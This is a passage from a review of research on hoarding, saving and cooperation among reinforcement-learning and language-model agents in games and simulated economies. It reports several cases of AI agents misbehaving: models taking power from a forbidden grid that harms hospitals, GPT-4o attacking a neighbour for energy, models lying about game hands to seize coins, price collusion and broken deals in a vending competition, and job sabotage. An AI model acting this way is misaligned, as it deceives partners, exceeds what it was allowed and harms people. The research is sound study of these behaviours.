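The researchers then tested each of 50 evolved agents alone, with no offspring and no regrowth, and measured how often it ate when food was in view. Nine of the 50 ate less readily when food was plentiful than when it was scarce. At a 5 per cent significance threshold, chance alone might produce two or three differences among 50 agents, so it probably doesn't explain all nine.

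Those nine agents conserved food in the test, even though it could not regrow there and holding back no longer produced more. This suggests that they carried over a habit from the crowded world to a solitary one. Holding back also did them little harm, because an agent already near its limit of 3 units gained little from another item.

When the researchers allowed the agents to reproduce during the test, average consumption rose by a statistically significant amount. It later fell as the agents spread out and stayed near food without eating it. Rivals therefore seem to have reduced restraint only temporarily. The newcomers were the agents' own offspring and used nearly the same policy, so unrelated rivals might have had a different effect.

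The evidence comes mainly from one of five runs. Three collapsed, and in the other surviving run nearly all the agents were travellers, probably because they had left no large patches of food to stay beside. The nine foragers show that restraint can evolve among rivals and persist when the agents are alone. They do not show that rivals were necessary, because the researchers did not also evolve agents without them.

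### Language models that play themselves

Researchers now also use self-play to train language models. In SPIRAL, a 2025 method from Bo Liu, Leon Guertler and colleagues, a model plays text versions of zero-sum games against itself and is rewarded for winning. The games include tic-tac-toe, a simplified form of poker and a negotiation game. The aim was to improve reasoning, and the main tests after training covered mathematics and general reasoning. Better scores on these tests do not show whether the model has become greedier or less willing to share.

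A language model also starts with habits learned from human writing, including writing about money, fairness and revenge. A greedy choice after self-play could therefore come from that text rather than from the games. Researchers would need to give the model the same choices before and after self-play, preferably in a game where both sides can gain, to see whether it had learned to treat a rival's loss as its own gain.

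## Training agents to cooperate

In a zero-sum game, an agent gains whenever its rival loses. When agents share a reward, a partner's gain is worth as much to an agent as its own, so the agent has no reason to guard its bin against that partner. The group may still have good reasons to keep a store.

### What a shared reward leaves in place

The earlier saving example shows which reasons to save remain when agents share a reward. Suppose two agents with logarithmic utility each have 10 units of food today and will have either 5 or 15 tomorrow. They can give each other food, and their shared reward is the sum of their utilities. The table gives the best amount for each to store, again with no discounting or spoilage. The figures do not come from a published study.

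| Situation | Each agent stores |
|---|---|
| Alone | 1.12 |
| Two partners whose harvests vary independently | 0.66 |
| Two partners whose harvests are good or bad together | 1.12 |
| The same, and another team takes half of tomorrow's harvest | 2.90 |

When two partners' harvests vary independently, half the time one does well while the other does badly, and they can split the food. Each partner therefore needs a smaller store than a lone agent does, and in a very large group agents need almost no store. If droughts hit everyone at once, partners need to store as much as a lone agent. A rival team that takes from the harvest makes partners store more, as a raider would with a lone agent.

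When agents share a reward, it also doesn't matter which of them holds the store. Partners whose harvests fail together should keep about 2.2 units between them, but one partner could hold all of it. An observer would then see one agent hoarding and the other saving nothing, although both have the same reward.

Agents that cooperate within a group can still exclude outsiders. The hiders in hide-and-seek won or lost as a team, and they locked away boxes that the seekers could have used. Yang and colleagues' assistants froze a bystander while helping their user. Agents may not need identical goals to avoid such conflict, since a correlation of about 0.2 between goals was enough on Harris and simonsdsuo's small grid.

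### Free-riding and credit

Free-riding means benefiting from a group's work without contributing to it. It can be an agent's best policy when agents have individual rewards. In the game Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody clears waste from the water supply, but each player earns most by picking apples while others clean.

Under a fully shared reward, an agent that stops working loses as much reward as everyone else, so it gains nothing by idling. Agents may become idle anyway, because the shared reward does not separate each agent's contribution from the others'. Suppose each agent's harvest varies independently by chance, with a standard deviation of one sack, and one agent tries a method that adds half a sack. If its reward is its own harvest, it has to detect a gain of half a sack against a standard deviation of one sack. If ten agents all receive the group's total, the standard deviation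 is about 3.2 sacks, and the agent needs ten times as many episodes to detect the gain as reliably. Its reward may also rise because a partner has improved, which reinforces whatever the agent happened to be doing.

Researchers call this the lazy agent problem. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) gives it as a reason not to train agents on the group's total reward. The paper adds that misleading rewards become more common as the group grows, that agents trained this way adapt too closely to their particular partners, and that a designer may not have access to everyone's rewards. The lazy agent problem may also be part of why, in Willis and colleagues' study, seven agents with equally shared rewards gathered less than one agent alone.

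### Individual rewards with a social term

Designers can instead keep individual rewards and add a term that depends on how the others are doing. Hughes and colleagues adapted a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999 to describe people who dislike unequal outcomes. In a group of N agents, agent i receives

U_i = r_i − (α/(N − 1)) · Σ max(r_j − r_i, 0) − (β/(N − 1)) · Σ max(r_i − r_j, 0)

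Here r_i is the agent's own reward, and each sum runs over all the other agents j. The number α sets how much the agent loses when others are ahead of it, which Hughes and colleagues liken to envy. The number β sets how much it loses when it is ahead of others, which they liken to guilt. Their best results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

Agents in a video game eat apples at different moments, so comparing their rewards at a single step would mean little. Hughes and colleagues therefore compared running scores, in which each apple counts fully at first and then fades. An agent can be penalised for the same apple over many steps, so even a small β has a large effect. Suppose β is 0.05 and, to use an invented figure, the score fades by 5 per cent per step. An agent that eats an apple while nobody else eats loses 0.05 points at once, slightly less at the next step, and about 1 point in all, which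 cancels the apple's reward.

Groups of five agents played two games, Cleanup and Harvest. In Harvest, apples regrow only near other apples. Agents whose reward had no social term did badly in both games.

| Social term | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt | Large improvement, if most of the group has it | Small improvement |
| Envy | No improvement | Large improvement, even if only one agent of the five has it |

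In Cleanup, an agent that is ahead can reduce its guilt penalty by clearing waste, because this grows apples for the others. In successful groups, two of the five agents did most of the cleaning. In Harvest, agents must leave some apples unpicked, and guilt does little to help them learn which ones. Envy works there because players can give up some reward to fine each other. Envious agents fine those that eat too many apples, which then learn to eat fewer. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt and envy terms, the benefit disappeared. The terms therefore seem to help by penalising overuse immediately, long before the apples run out.

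Both terms have serious drawbacks. In Harvest, the fines used up a large part of the group's gains. Agents with the guilt term were easy to exploit, so most of the group had to have it for it to work.

Envy can also give an agent a reason to destroy goods it cannot use. In one test, two agents sat in separate rooms, and the agent with fewer apples could press a button that removed all of the other agent's uneaten apples. A selfish agent has no reason to press it, but the envious agents did. If one agent has 5 apples and the other 10, the formula gives an envious agent with α at 5 a total of 5 − 25 = −20. Once the other agent's apples are gone, its total rises to 5. A researcher who recorded only the attack on a richer neighbour might wrongly conclude that the agent wanted the neighbour's apples.

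McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, used a different term, based on what psychologists call social value orientation, a person's preferred division of rewards between themselves and others. They express a division as an angle:

θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

An agent that earns everything sees an angle of 0°, equal rewards give 45°, and an agent that earns nothing while others earn something sees 90°. Each agent has a target angle, θ_SVO, and receives

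U_i = r_i − w · |θ_SVO − θ|

where w sets the strength of the preference. The angle depends only on proportions, so a group in which everyone earns 1 point and a group in which everyone earns 100 have the same angle.

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, five at a time, in Cleanup and in HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with separate patches that never regrow once empty. In some populations all the agents had the same target, while in others the targets varied around an average. The equality score is 1 when everyone earns the same and 0 when one agent earns everything.

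| Target angles | HarvestPatch, total reward | HarvestPatch, equality | Cleanup, total reward | Cleanup, equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The populations of pure altruists produced a lot, but most of the agents supported the group while a few specialised in eating the apples and collected most of them. An agent with a target of 90° meets it only if it earns nothing while others earn something, and not every agent can do that at once. The few that collected most of the apples had the same altruistic term in their reward as the rest, so large holdings are a poor guide to what an agent's reward favours.

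In the mixed populations, agents with higher targets were less likely to eat the last apple in a patch, stayed further from other agents and cleaned more. The median agent also earned more in mixed populations than in uniform ones. McKee and colleagues credit the diversity, but their comparison does not isolate its effect. They did not train a uniform population at 75°, and at 45°, the only average target that mixed and uniform populations shared, mixing the targets made little difference.

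Hughes and colleagues illustrate the problem they study with the example of people filling a common food store before a harsh winter. The social terms affected conserving, cleaning and fining, but neither Hughes and colleagues' games nor McKee and colleagues' have a store, so the experiments cannot show how the terms affect saving.

### Barter and goods for resale

Agents may also share because they benefit individually. Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents that could carry and trade fruit. Apple farmers pick ripe apples immediately but have only a 5 per cent chance per step of picking bananas, and they get 8 points for eating a banana and 1 for an apple. For banana farmers, these skills and rewards are reversed. Any agent can advertise an offer, such as one apple for one banana. If two nearby agents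 make compatible offers, the program swaps the fruit.

Agents that go 30 steps without food also lose 1 point per step until they eat. They soon learned to avoid this penalty almost entirely, but removing it still had a large effect.

| Version | Spare fruit | Trade |
|---|---|---|
| With the hunger penalty | Agents carry extra fruit of the kind they pick easily | Appears quickly |
| Without the penalty | Less than one fruit of each kind on average | Almost none |
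| Without the penalty, and farmers can pick only their own kind | Almost none at first, extra fruit later | Appears later |

The hunger penalty would give a lone agent the same reason to carry spare fruit, because it cannot be sure of finding a tree in time. In this environment, agents could also trade the fruit they kept against hunger. The last version had no hunger, but agents still began to carry extra fruit at about the time they began to trade. This suggests that agents may also hold goods because others will want to buy them, a motive distinct from rivalry and precaution.

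Some agents held fruit for resale. Johanson and colleagues divided a map into an apple-rich region, a banana-rich region and a middle region with few trees, separated by walls that agents could trade across but not walk through. When the middle region had a quarter of its usual trees, half of the agents there learned to buy fruit on one side and sell it on the other. At typical prices, an apple farmer could trade one banana for three apples on one side, then sell them on the other at three bananas for every two apples, ending up with 4.5 bananas. To do this, it first had to give up a banana, the food it earned most from eating. Among apple farmers in the middle region, these merchants earned 22 per cent more than the other agents. Among banana farmers there, they earned 32 per cent more.

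The merchants resold fruit and did not have large stocks at the end of an episode. One apple farmer bought about 52 apples per episode, picked 48 and sold 95. The merchants finished with four to six pieces of fruit on average, compared with two or three for agents that only sold what they picked. Leftover fruit is worthless when an episode ends, which gave the merchants a reason to sell it before then, so these figures do not show how much they carried earlier.

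Trade also needed particular conditions. No merchants appeared when the middle region had at least half its usual number of trees, or when the map had no walls. The trading system made theft impossible. When Johanson and colleagues replaced offers with actions for dropping fruit or giving it to a neighbour, the agents almost immediately stopped using those actions.

### Food around a campfire

In *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Garbus and Pollack, 2023), agents learned to exchange food by dropping it and picking it up. Four agents gather fruit on one side of a map and greens on the other. At each step, an agent eats a little of whatever it carries, earning 1 point if it has both foods and 0.1 if it has only one. A day is long enough to empty one patch. At night, agents lose up to 10 points per step in the dark, so they gather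 around a campfire, where they have nothing else to do.

For a long time the agents only waited there, but in four of five runs they eventually formed pairs that traded. The partners stand a square apart, each drops half a unit, and they swap places to collect what the other dropped. Garbus and Pollack estimate that an agent gains about 4.5 points from each exchange and loses only 0.5 if its partner cheats it out of half a unit.

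In the fifth run, two agents gathered from the same fruit patch, and only one agent had greens to trade with them. That agent dropped some greens to draw one fruit gatherer away, then traded with the other. When the researchers took control of the agent with greens and stopped it from dropping any, the gatherer that usually collected them blocked the trade and seized food. The agent gave food away because it gained more from an undisturbed trade than it lost. Garbus and Pollack compare this to tolerated theft, in which animals or people let others take food because they would lose more by defending it than by giving it up. Similar behaviour appeared in three of ten further runs with unequal amounts of the two foods.

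These exchanges depended on the night penalty, which kept the agents together around the fire. When the researchers cut the maximum penalty from 10 points to 3, agents stayed out to gather both foods themselves and exchanged less. Without a penalty, they sometimes dropped surplus food that they would never eat, but got almost nothing in return.

Storing food can also replace trading it. Garbus and Pollack point out that if the map has too much fruit, an agent could gather fruit one day and greens the next, and live partly on leftovers. An agent with reliable partners may therefore store little because it can trade, while a lone agent in the same world would have to store food.

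### New partners and selfish agents

Garbus and Pollack tested their traders by taking control of individual agents. They could never cheat an agent's usual partner, which always took back its food if it got nothing in return. But an outsider could steal at least once from seven of the eight pairs. When the researchers kept the usual partners away from the fire, some of the remaining agents traded almost as much as before, while others did not trade at all. Many of the agents had learned to trade with one particular partner. A later study of mixed orientations, *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023), calls the ability to cope with new partners under-explored.

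Training can remove the cooperative habits that language models learn from human text, which might otherwise make their sharing more robust. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several open models by self-play, with individual rewards, in games where both sides can gain, and all the models became greedy.

In one of the games, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins each round. One player values each coin at 10 points and the other at 1. Each knows only its own hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the player with the winning hand values the coins more, so they have to talk to find out who should get them. Each player averages 50 points per round if the one that values the coins more always takes all ten, but only 27.5 if both always demand everything, because they then split the coins. The greedy models often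 told the truth about their hands and then demanded every coin.

Piche and colleagues also trained models on the sum of both players' rewards, and others with a method called Advantage Alignment. In reinforcement learning, an action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the agent's average. Advantage Alignment replaces agent 1's advantage at step t with

A₁(t) + bγ · A₂(t) · Σ γ^(t−k) A₁(k)

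where A₂ is the partner's advantage, b sets the strength of the added term, and the sum runs over earlier steps k. If agent 1 has recently done well, the sum is positive and training reinforces actions that help the partner. If it has done badly, training reinforces actions that hurt the partner. The result resembles tit-for-tat, in which a player repeats whatever its partner did last.

| Training | Score with its own kind | Score against a greedy model | Greedy model's score |
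|---|---|---|---|
| Individual reward | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed reward | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

The models trained on the sum of the agents' rewards did best together and worst against a greedy partner. Models trained with Advantage Alignment gained less from cooperation but were much better protected against greedy partners, although two of the eight training runs still produced greedy models. The method also requires information about the partner's rewards during training, so it doesn't suit companies that train their agents separately. The successful runs all used a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and an attempt with Olmo 3 failed.

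The researchers then trained new models against partners that no longer learned. Against GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model set to reason only briefly, the new model learned to take more and more, sometimes by falsely stating which hand wins. Against an Advantage Alignment model, it learned to cooperate. So even training in which only one model learns can teach greed or sharing, depending on whether the partner retaliates.

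Models with no special training in such games also cooperate less than their training on human text might suggest. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning ability made models less cooperative when they could contribute to a common fund. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that six recent models consistently acted selfishly in games played once, with or without reasoning. One of the games was a prisoner's dilemma in which a player could give up 1 point so that the other gained 2.

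Tewolde and colleagues then changed the rules and found that agents cooperated when they played repeatedly with the same partner, but much less when partners varied. Binding contracts and a mediator that could act for both players worked best. Under the new rules, cooperation increased in a simulated population where more successful models became more common. As in Wang and colleagues' games, selection for individual success still allowed cooperation, as long as selfish agents could not profit from generous ones.

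### What low holdings can mean

Cooperative training tends to make agents look less acquisitive, regardless of what they have learned. An agent with a shared reward may leave its own bin empty because its training favoured giving food to whoever needs it most, because a partner's bin was just as useful, or because food never ran short.

An agent that keeps giving to a selfish partner may be making the right choice. Piche and colleagues trained their cooperative models on summed reward, and by that measure the models were right to keep giving to greedy ones. A cooperative model and a greedy model together averaged about 68 points per round, compared with 55 for two greedy models.

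A researcher could learn more by giving the agent a private food store, a partner that eats whatever it is given, and a coming season when food is scarce. If the agent still shares after it has had time to learn that stored food would last it through that season, its sharing no longer depends on storage being useless. If it starts to fill the store, its earlier restraint came from its training conditions.

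## Language-model agents in simulated economies

Researchers have also placed language models in simulated economies, where they can trade, save, work and fight. In most of these studies, the researchers don't train the model in the economy. They describe the situation in a prompt, ask for the next action, and report the result before asking again. The model's behavior therefore depends largely on what it learned beforehand, mostly from human writing, which includes many accounts of famine, price wars, hoarding and theft.

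Testing a language model alone on the island gives limited evidence about whether agents need rivals to learn to save. Unlike a network with random starting weights, the model has already learned about saving from text written by people who had neighbours, so rivals are still present in its training text.

Two kinds of comparison are still useful. A researcher can compare one model's behavior in two situations, since its background is the same in both. It is better to train the model in the economy and compare its behavior before and after training. Only one of the studies below trained agents this way.

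### Foraging alone and starving in pairs

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed eight models on a grid with food. Moving uses 2 units of energy, staying put uses 1, and each item of food provides 50. An agent that runs out of energy dies. The researchers explained these rules to the models but did not tell them to survive or give them any other goal.

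Models foraged even when they were alone. GPT-4.1 gathered nearly 3,000 units of energy in 200 steps, although moving at every step would have used only 400. That is acquisitive by the definition used here, but the agent had little else to do, and there was no penalty for carrying energy. The models gathered two to three times as much when they received the map as a list of coordinates instead of a grid of characters, so the amount depended partly on how well they could interpret the map. They may also have been given a hint of rivals, because the paper describes the basic instructions as identical in all experiments, and those instructions mention killing other agents for their energy.

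A second experiment examined reserves in a growing population rather than in solitary agents. The GPT-4o-mini agents could spend 150 units to produce offspring, but could not attack or share. Most reproduced soon after reaching 150 units, while a minority first built up larger reserves. An agent that reproduces with exactly 150 units has nothing left to live on, so a larger reserve is sensible even if no other agent can steal it. But the larger reserves may not have been deliberate. In a sample response from another experiment, an agent with 343 units and plenty of food nearby stayed where it was.

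The researchers then put two agents side by side with 20 units each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked its neighbour in 83.3 per cent of trials and the two Gemini 2.5 models did so in 50 per cent. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared energy in 83.3 per cent of trials. When the researchers added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game", GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50 per cent.

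All these percentages are multiples of one sixth, and the standard deviations are also consistent with six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o went from five attacks to one, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 8 per cent of the time. All eight models are also well out of date.

GPT-4o may have responded to the game sentence because it was trained on human writing, and people write differently about starving and about playing a game. The sentence changed nothing about food, energy or death, so an agent that had learned to attack from the rewards of this world would have had no reason to respond to it. This explanation is simpler than Masumori and Ikegami's interpretation that the model's aggression reflected a genuine survival instinct. They themselves suggest that the models' survival habits come from human text.

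### Taking more than enough

In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) measured how much power models took compared with what they needed. Four copies of one model tried to last 13 turns, each using one unit of power per turn. They could draw on a shared battery or take 10 units at a time from an unlimited city grid. The researchers told the models that tapping the grid was forbidden and would harm people by cutting power to hospitals and homes.

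The study's Greed Index is the total power the group takes, divided by the 50 units that four agents need to last the whole game. In the version with the most resources, each agent starts with 30 units, more than twice what it will use, so everyone could survive with an index of 0. The eleven models' averages ranged from 0.42 to 5.92.

| Model | Index when agents start with 30 units | Index when agents start with 10 units |
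|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.18 | 1.88 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.54 | 7.40 |
| o4-mini | 5.92 | 7.04 |

An index of 5.92 means that the four agents took 296 units on top of the 120 they started with. The published averages imply that ten of the eleven models drained the shared battery in every run of this version, although no agent needed it. When agents started with 10 units, they needed only 10 more between them, which is an index of 0.2. Claude 3.5 Haiku's agents took about that much but divided it so unevenly that only 45 per cent survived.

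Rivalry gave these agents little reason to take so much. They could not steal from one another, and the grid never ran out, so they had reason to compete only for the shared battery. Some agents seem to have misjudged what they needed. One Gemini 2.0 Flash agent called 16 units "dangerously low" with nine turns left. Not knowing how fast it will use its store gives an agent a reason to take more as a precaution, but this agent could have worked out the rate from its recent power levels. The researchers also told the agents to survive by maintaining their power, which a model might take as a reason to keep the level high. They never ran an agent alone, so the study cannot show how much the presence of other agents mattered.

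### Changing the goal or the rules

Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, compared two groups of agents whose instructions differed mainly in one line. Five small models gain energy by answering exam questions over 30 rounds. Generating text uses energy, and larger models use more. A model that runs out shuts down until another donates energy to it. The researchers told all the agents to stay active. They also told each agent in one group to maximise its own energy, and each agent in the other to maximise the total energy of all agents. They ran each version five times.

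| Result | Maximise own energy | Maximise the group's energy |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds active, three smallest models | 30.0, 30.0, 30.0 | 23.8, 30.0, 28.8 |
| Rounds active, Qwen3-8B | 14.0 | 19.2 |
| Rounds active, Qwen3.5-9B | 5.2 | 10.4 |
| Share of each model's actions spent donating | 0% | 0% to 29% |
| Energy earned per unit spent, across models | 0.38 to 1.42 | 0.36 to 0.91 |

Nearly all the donations went to the two largest models, which kept running out of resources. When Hansen and colleagues stopped charging larger models more, no model ran out and none donated, even with the group goal. So the agents had been donating to rescue one another rather than to even out their stocks.

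The rescues probably worked against the goal. Under the group instruction, the largest model earned only 0.36 units for each unit it spent, so most of the energy donated to it was lost. An agent trained with the group's total as its reward might learn to leave that model switched off. The prompted models may have helped out of a habit learned from text, without working out whether helping would raise the group's total.

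In another version, an agent could spend 10 units and its turn to make a job worthless to everyone. Only Qwen3-8B did this, four times, and only when told to maximize its own energy. That goal gives an agent little reason for sabotage, because reducing others' energy does not increase its own. Telling agents to finish ahead of the others would have been a harder test. The agents' energy stocks also cannot show whether they are acquisitive, because they were told to maximize energy under both instructions.

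Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, varied the rules and prescribed no economic strategy. Six agents can send messages, vote, transfer energy and do paid cybersecurity tasks. Three tasks are available each day. Each agent pays 3 units of energy a day and drops out when it has none left. In the main experiment, agents made 86 transfers across twelve worlds. Of the 34 transfers to agents that had too little energy for the next day's charge, 32 gave them enough. Agents made no transfers in a world without paid tasks, but the researchers ran only one such world.

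In four worlds, the researchers also removed the effects of running out of energy, though agents could still see and transfer it. Transfers fell to 1, from 41 in the matching worlds where energy mattered. Agents still competed for elected office, which let the winner decide who got the paid tasks. They held 89 contested elections over a combined 100 days. They also made 36 promises of access to work, compared with 10 in six worlds where energy mattered, partly because no agents dropped out, which left more time to make promises.

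A need for reserves therefore seems to explain the transfers much better than it explains the struggle over work. The struggle resembles "guns versus butter" models, in which agents have reason to seize and guard resources even when they have no reason to save them. But a learner rewarded only for surviving would have had no reason to want the work once energy stopped mattering. The models may have campaigned because the researchers gave them elections and human text contains many examples of candidates campaigning.

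Removing the instruction to survive made little difference. Every agent in those four worlds still dropped out before the end, and the number of transfers that kept a poorer agent going changed by only 0.5 per world. One sentence appeared to have a large effect on GPT-4o in the starvation trials but had little effect here, so generalising about wording from either study is risky.

### The same business alone and with competitors

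Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *MemeEconomy*, tested the same ten models in a market both alone and together. In each round, a model reads about a news event, then chooses an internet meme and an online community to post it in. It earns points based on the post's popularity. Some memes are harmful, for example because they use slurs or spread false claims. Harmful memes may be removed by moderators and, on average, earn less than the best alternative.

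Each model first played alone under ordinary instructions, then alone under threat of elimination if it missed an earnings target. Finally, all ten competed in a tournament. The table shows the share of rounds in which models chose a harmful meme.

| Model | Alone | Alone, threatened with elimination | Against nine competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 39.1% | 60.9% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 31.3% | 57.6% | 21.7% |
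| Qwen3-32B | 45.5% | 56.9% | 62.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 72.4% | 84.9% | 91.7% |
| Average of all ten models | 42.9% | 57.8% | 46.3% |

The threat increased harmful choices in every model, by 14.8 percentage points on average. Sakib and colleagues tested parts of the threat separately and found that the elimination rule mattered more than the reward or the threatening language. Six models made more harmful choices in competition than in the ordinary solo runs and four made fewer, for an average increase of 3.3 points. Most of the tournament rates appear to be based on 24 rounds, so the average increase is less than one harmful choice per model. The tournament also penalised models for choosing the same community, so competition was not the only difference from the solo runs.

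An insecure future thus changed these models' behaviour more consistently than rivals did, and it did so when they were alone. However, the study measured harmful choices, not how much the models kept in reserve. The models also did not learn to make these choices from the market, since harmful choices brought no advantage there and the models' behaviour changed from the first round. Sakib and colleagues suggest that the models already expected provocative content to be popular. If so, the threat led them to act on an assumption they had acquired before the experiment.

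Vending-Bench, a test from the AI safety company Andon Labs, measures how much money a model has after running a vending machine business for a simulated year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the solo version, in which the model has to deal with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is the model's final balance, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000.

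Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a competitive run that summer with Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. The models could email one another under pseudonyms and began to coordinate prices after learning that their machines would compete on a busy San Francisco street. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a price floor and then undercut it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the most money, averaging $11,182.

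The two versions measure stored wealth with and without competitors, which few other experiments do. Competitors take some of a model's customers, so a smaller balance on a shared street would not mean that the model had become less acquisitive. A model that ends the year with a lot of money has done the task it was set, because the balance is the score. The models did not train in either version, so any difference would come from how they respond to competitors, not from what they learned by competing.

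### Restraint between sellers

Rival sellers can also earn more by producing less. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, tested this in a Cournot game, in which sellers choose how much to produce and the price falls as their combined output rises. In the version they studied most closely, a seller that produces x units earns x × (15 − the two sellers' total output). At the Nash equilibrium, each produces 5 units and earns 25, but each would earn about 28.1 if both produced 3.75.

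Two agents cut their output from 5 units to 3.75 by the fifth round. When the researchers made one overproduce, the other raised its output in response, then lowered it once the first backed down. In a test of how the end of the game affects play, an agent began to produce more in the ninth round and acted purely in its own interest in the last round. When Yao and colleagues told agents to consider only the current round, the agents settled at the equilibrium.

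In their other game, agents bid for shares of a resource. The agents again did better than at equilibrium, but the researchers had told them that everyone would gain from lower bids and had advised them to match low bids and punish high ones. The result therefore mainly shows that the models could follow a cooperative strategy. Cooperation made the agents richer in both games, so restraint towards a rival can help an agent accumulate more, though in a real market the extra money would come from buyers.

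### Training a model among competitors

In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) trained a model in two simulated markets. In the first, five firms sell the same product, which costs them $1 per unit. About 30 customers arrive each day, and each compares a few firms and buys from the cheapest. A firm pays $2 a day in overheads and closes for good if its cash falls below zero.

These rules give a firm reasons both to hold cash and to avoid holding much. Cash protects it from closure, but the researchers' profit formula also deducts 5 per cent of its cash each day, much as rot would reduce a store of grain. Suppose a firm sells six units a day at $2 each. After paying for the goods and overheads, it has $4 left, exactly the daily deduction on $80. Any larger reserve would shrink towards $80, including the $500 with which each firm starts in the main tests. (This calculation uses the published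 settings and does not come from the study.)

Before any training, many firms went bankrupt because they kept undercutting one another until they were selling below cost. When customers compared three firms, this happened to 87 per cent of Gemini 3 Flash's firms and 67 per cent of GPT-5.4's, but to none of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. Karten and colleagues contrast this undercutting with earlier pricing and trading agents trained by reinforcement learning, which learned to keep prices or profits above the competitive level. They also note that models formed price cartels in an earlier competitive version of Vending-Bench. Once its rivals were gone, one Gemini firm was able to raise its price to about 3.4 times its cost, although the model itself had not changed.

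The researchers then trained Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning. Its opponents were fixed copies of the original model, so by the definition used here this was single-agent training, even though the model had competitors. The researchers cast the trained model as a "Stabilizing Firm" and instructed it never to sell below cost, not to follow competitors' price cuts, and to buy only as much stock as it expected to sell. At first all five firms had this role. As more firms survived, the researchers added markets where fewer firms had it.

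Over 27 rounds of training, the proportion of firms that survived rose from 21 to 87 per cent, and prices settled near $2. Survival among firms without the stabilising role also rose, from zero to 68 per cent, because the trained firms no longer competed to sell below cost.

In the second market, agents buy used cars on people's behalf, and one fraudster poses as several of the sellers. The researchers trained a buyer, and the share of fraudulent sellers it detected rose from 88 to 92 per cent, even as the researchers added more of these sellers.

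Karten and colleagues combine the results from both markets into an "economic alignment score":

EAS = ¼ · [(1 − b)(1 − v) + d(1 − q) + m + p]

The first part rewards stability and depends on b, the share of firms that go bankrupt, and v, how much prices fluctuate. The second rewards resistance to fraud and depends on d, the share of fraudulent sellers that buyers detect, and q, the rate at which buyers purchase from them anyway. The trained buyer's q was 11 per cent, so this part comes to 0.92 × 0.89, or about 0.82. The last two parts are the market's survival rate, m, and the agent's profit, p. The researchers scale each part relative to the best model they tested, so adding a new model can change the others' scores.

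Training raised the model's score from 0.47 to 0.79, the highest of 20 models. Hermes 3 405B came second with 0.72, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.60. This comparison favours the trained model because none of the others had practised in these markets. The trained model's improvement over its starting score is better evidence of the effect of training, because both versions had learned from the same human text.

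A higher score does not show whether the model became more or less acquisitive, because only a quarter of the score depends on profit and none of it depends directly on how much cash or stock a firm keeps. A model that made no profit could score 0.75. It is also hard to tell where the restraint came from, because the researchers' instructions called for a price floor and careful buying before training began. Training seems to have made the model better at following a strategy already in its prompt.

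Even so, the Agent Bazaar experiment shows that training among competitors need not make a model greedier. The opponents were ordinary copies of the starting model, and the restraint came from the instructions and a reward that depended partly on the health of the market. Piche and colleagues had also found that a model could learn to cooperate with a partner that no longer learned, provided the partner retaliated.

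Training also kept the model close to habits it had learned from text, because the researchers penalised it for moving too far from the original model's behaviour. They did not train a copy as the only firm in the market or against competitors that were also learning, though they suggest self-play as a next step. Without those versions, it is impossible to tell how much of what the model learned about prices and stock depended on having rivals.

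## How to compare solitary and competitive training fairly

Even if Karten and colleagues had trained their model both alone and among learning competitors, they could have drawn the wrong conclusion, because adding learners changes much more than the amount of rivalry.

### What else changes when learners are added

Adding agents without enlarging the world may leave each one with fewer resources, as in Willis and colleagues' game, where larger groups shared the same six apple patches. Enlarging the world creates a different problem because the map then changes along with the number of agents, as it did when Perolat and colleagues moved from one agent to twelve.

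Rivals also affect which problems an agent meets, and in what order. In hide-and-seek, each team's new strategy became the other team's next problem. But this sequence also depended on varied starting layouts, since fewer of the six phases appeared when Baker and colleagues varied the layouts less. Varied maps may likewise account for some of the exploration that rivals seemed to produce in *Neural MMO*.

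Other agents can make a task harder to learn even if they do nothing clever. Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments*, tested three simple learning programs in a world of nine cells, with scores from −1 to 1. After 10,000 steps alone, each program approached a scripted agent's score of slightly above 0.5. When all three shared the world with an agent that moved at random, none reached 0.02 in the same number of steps, although an even four-way split of 0.5 would have given each about 0.13.

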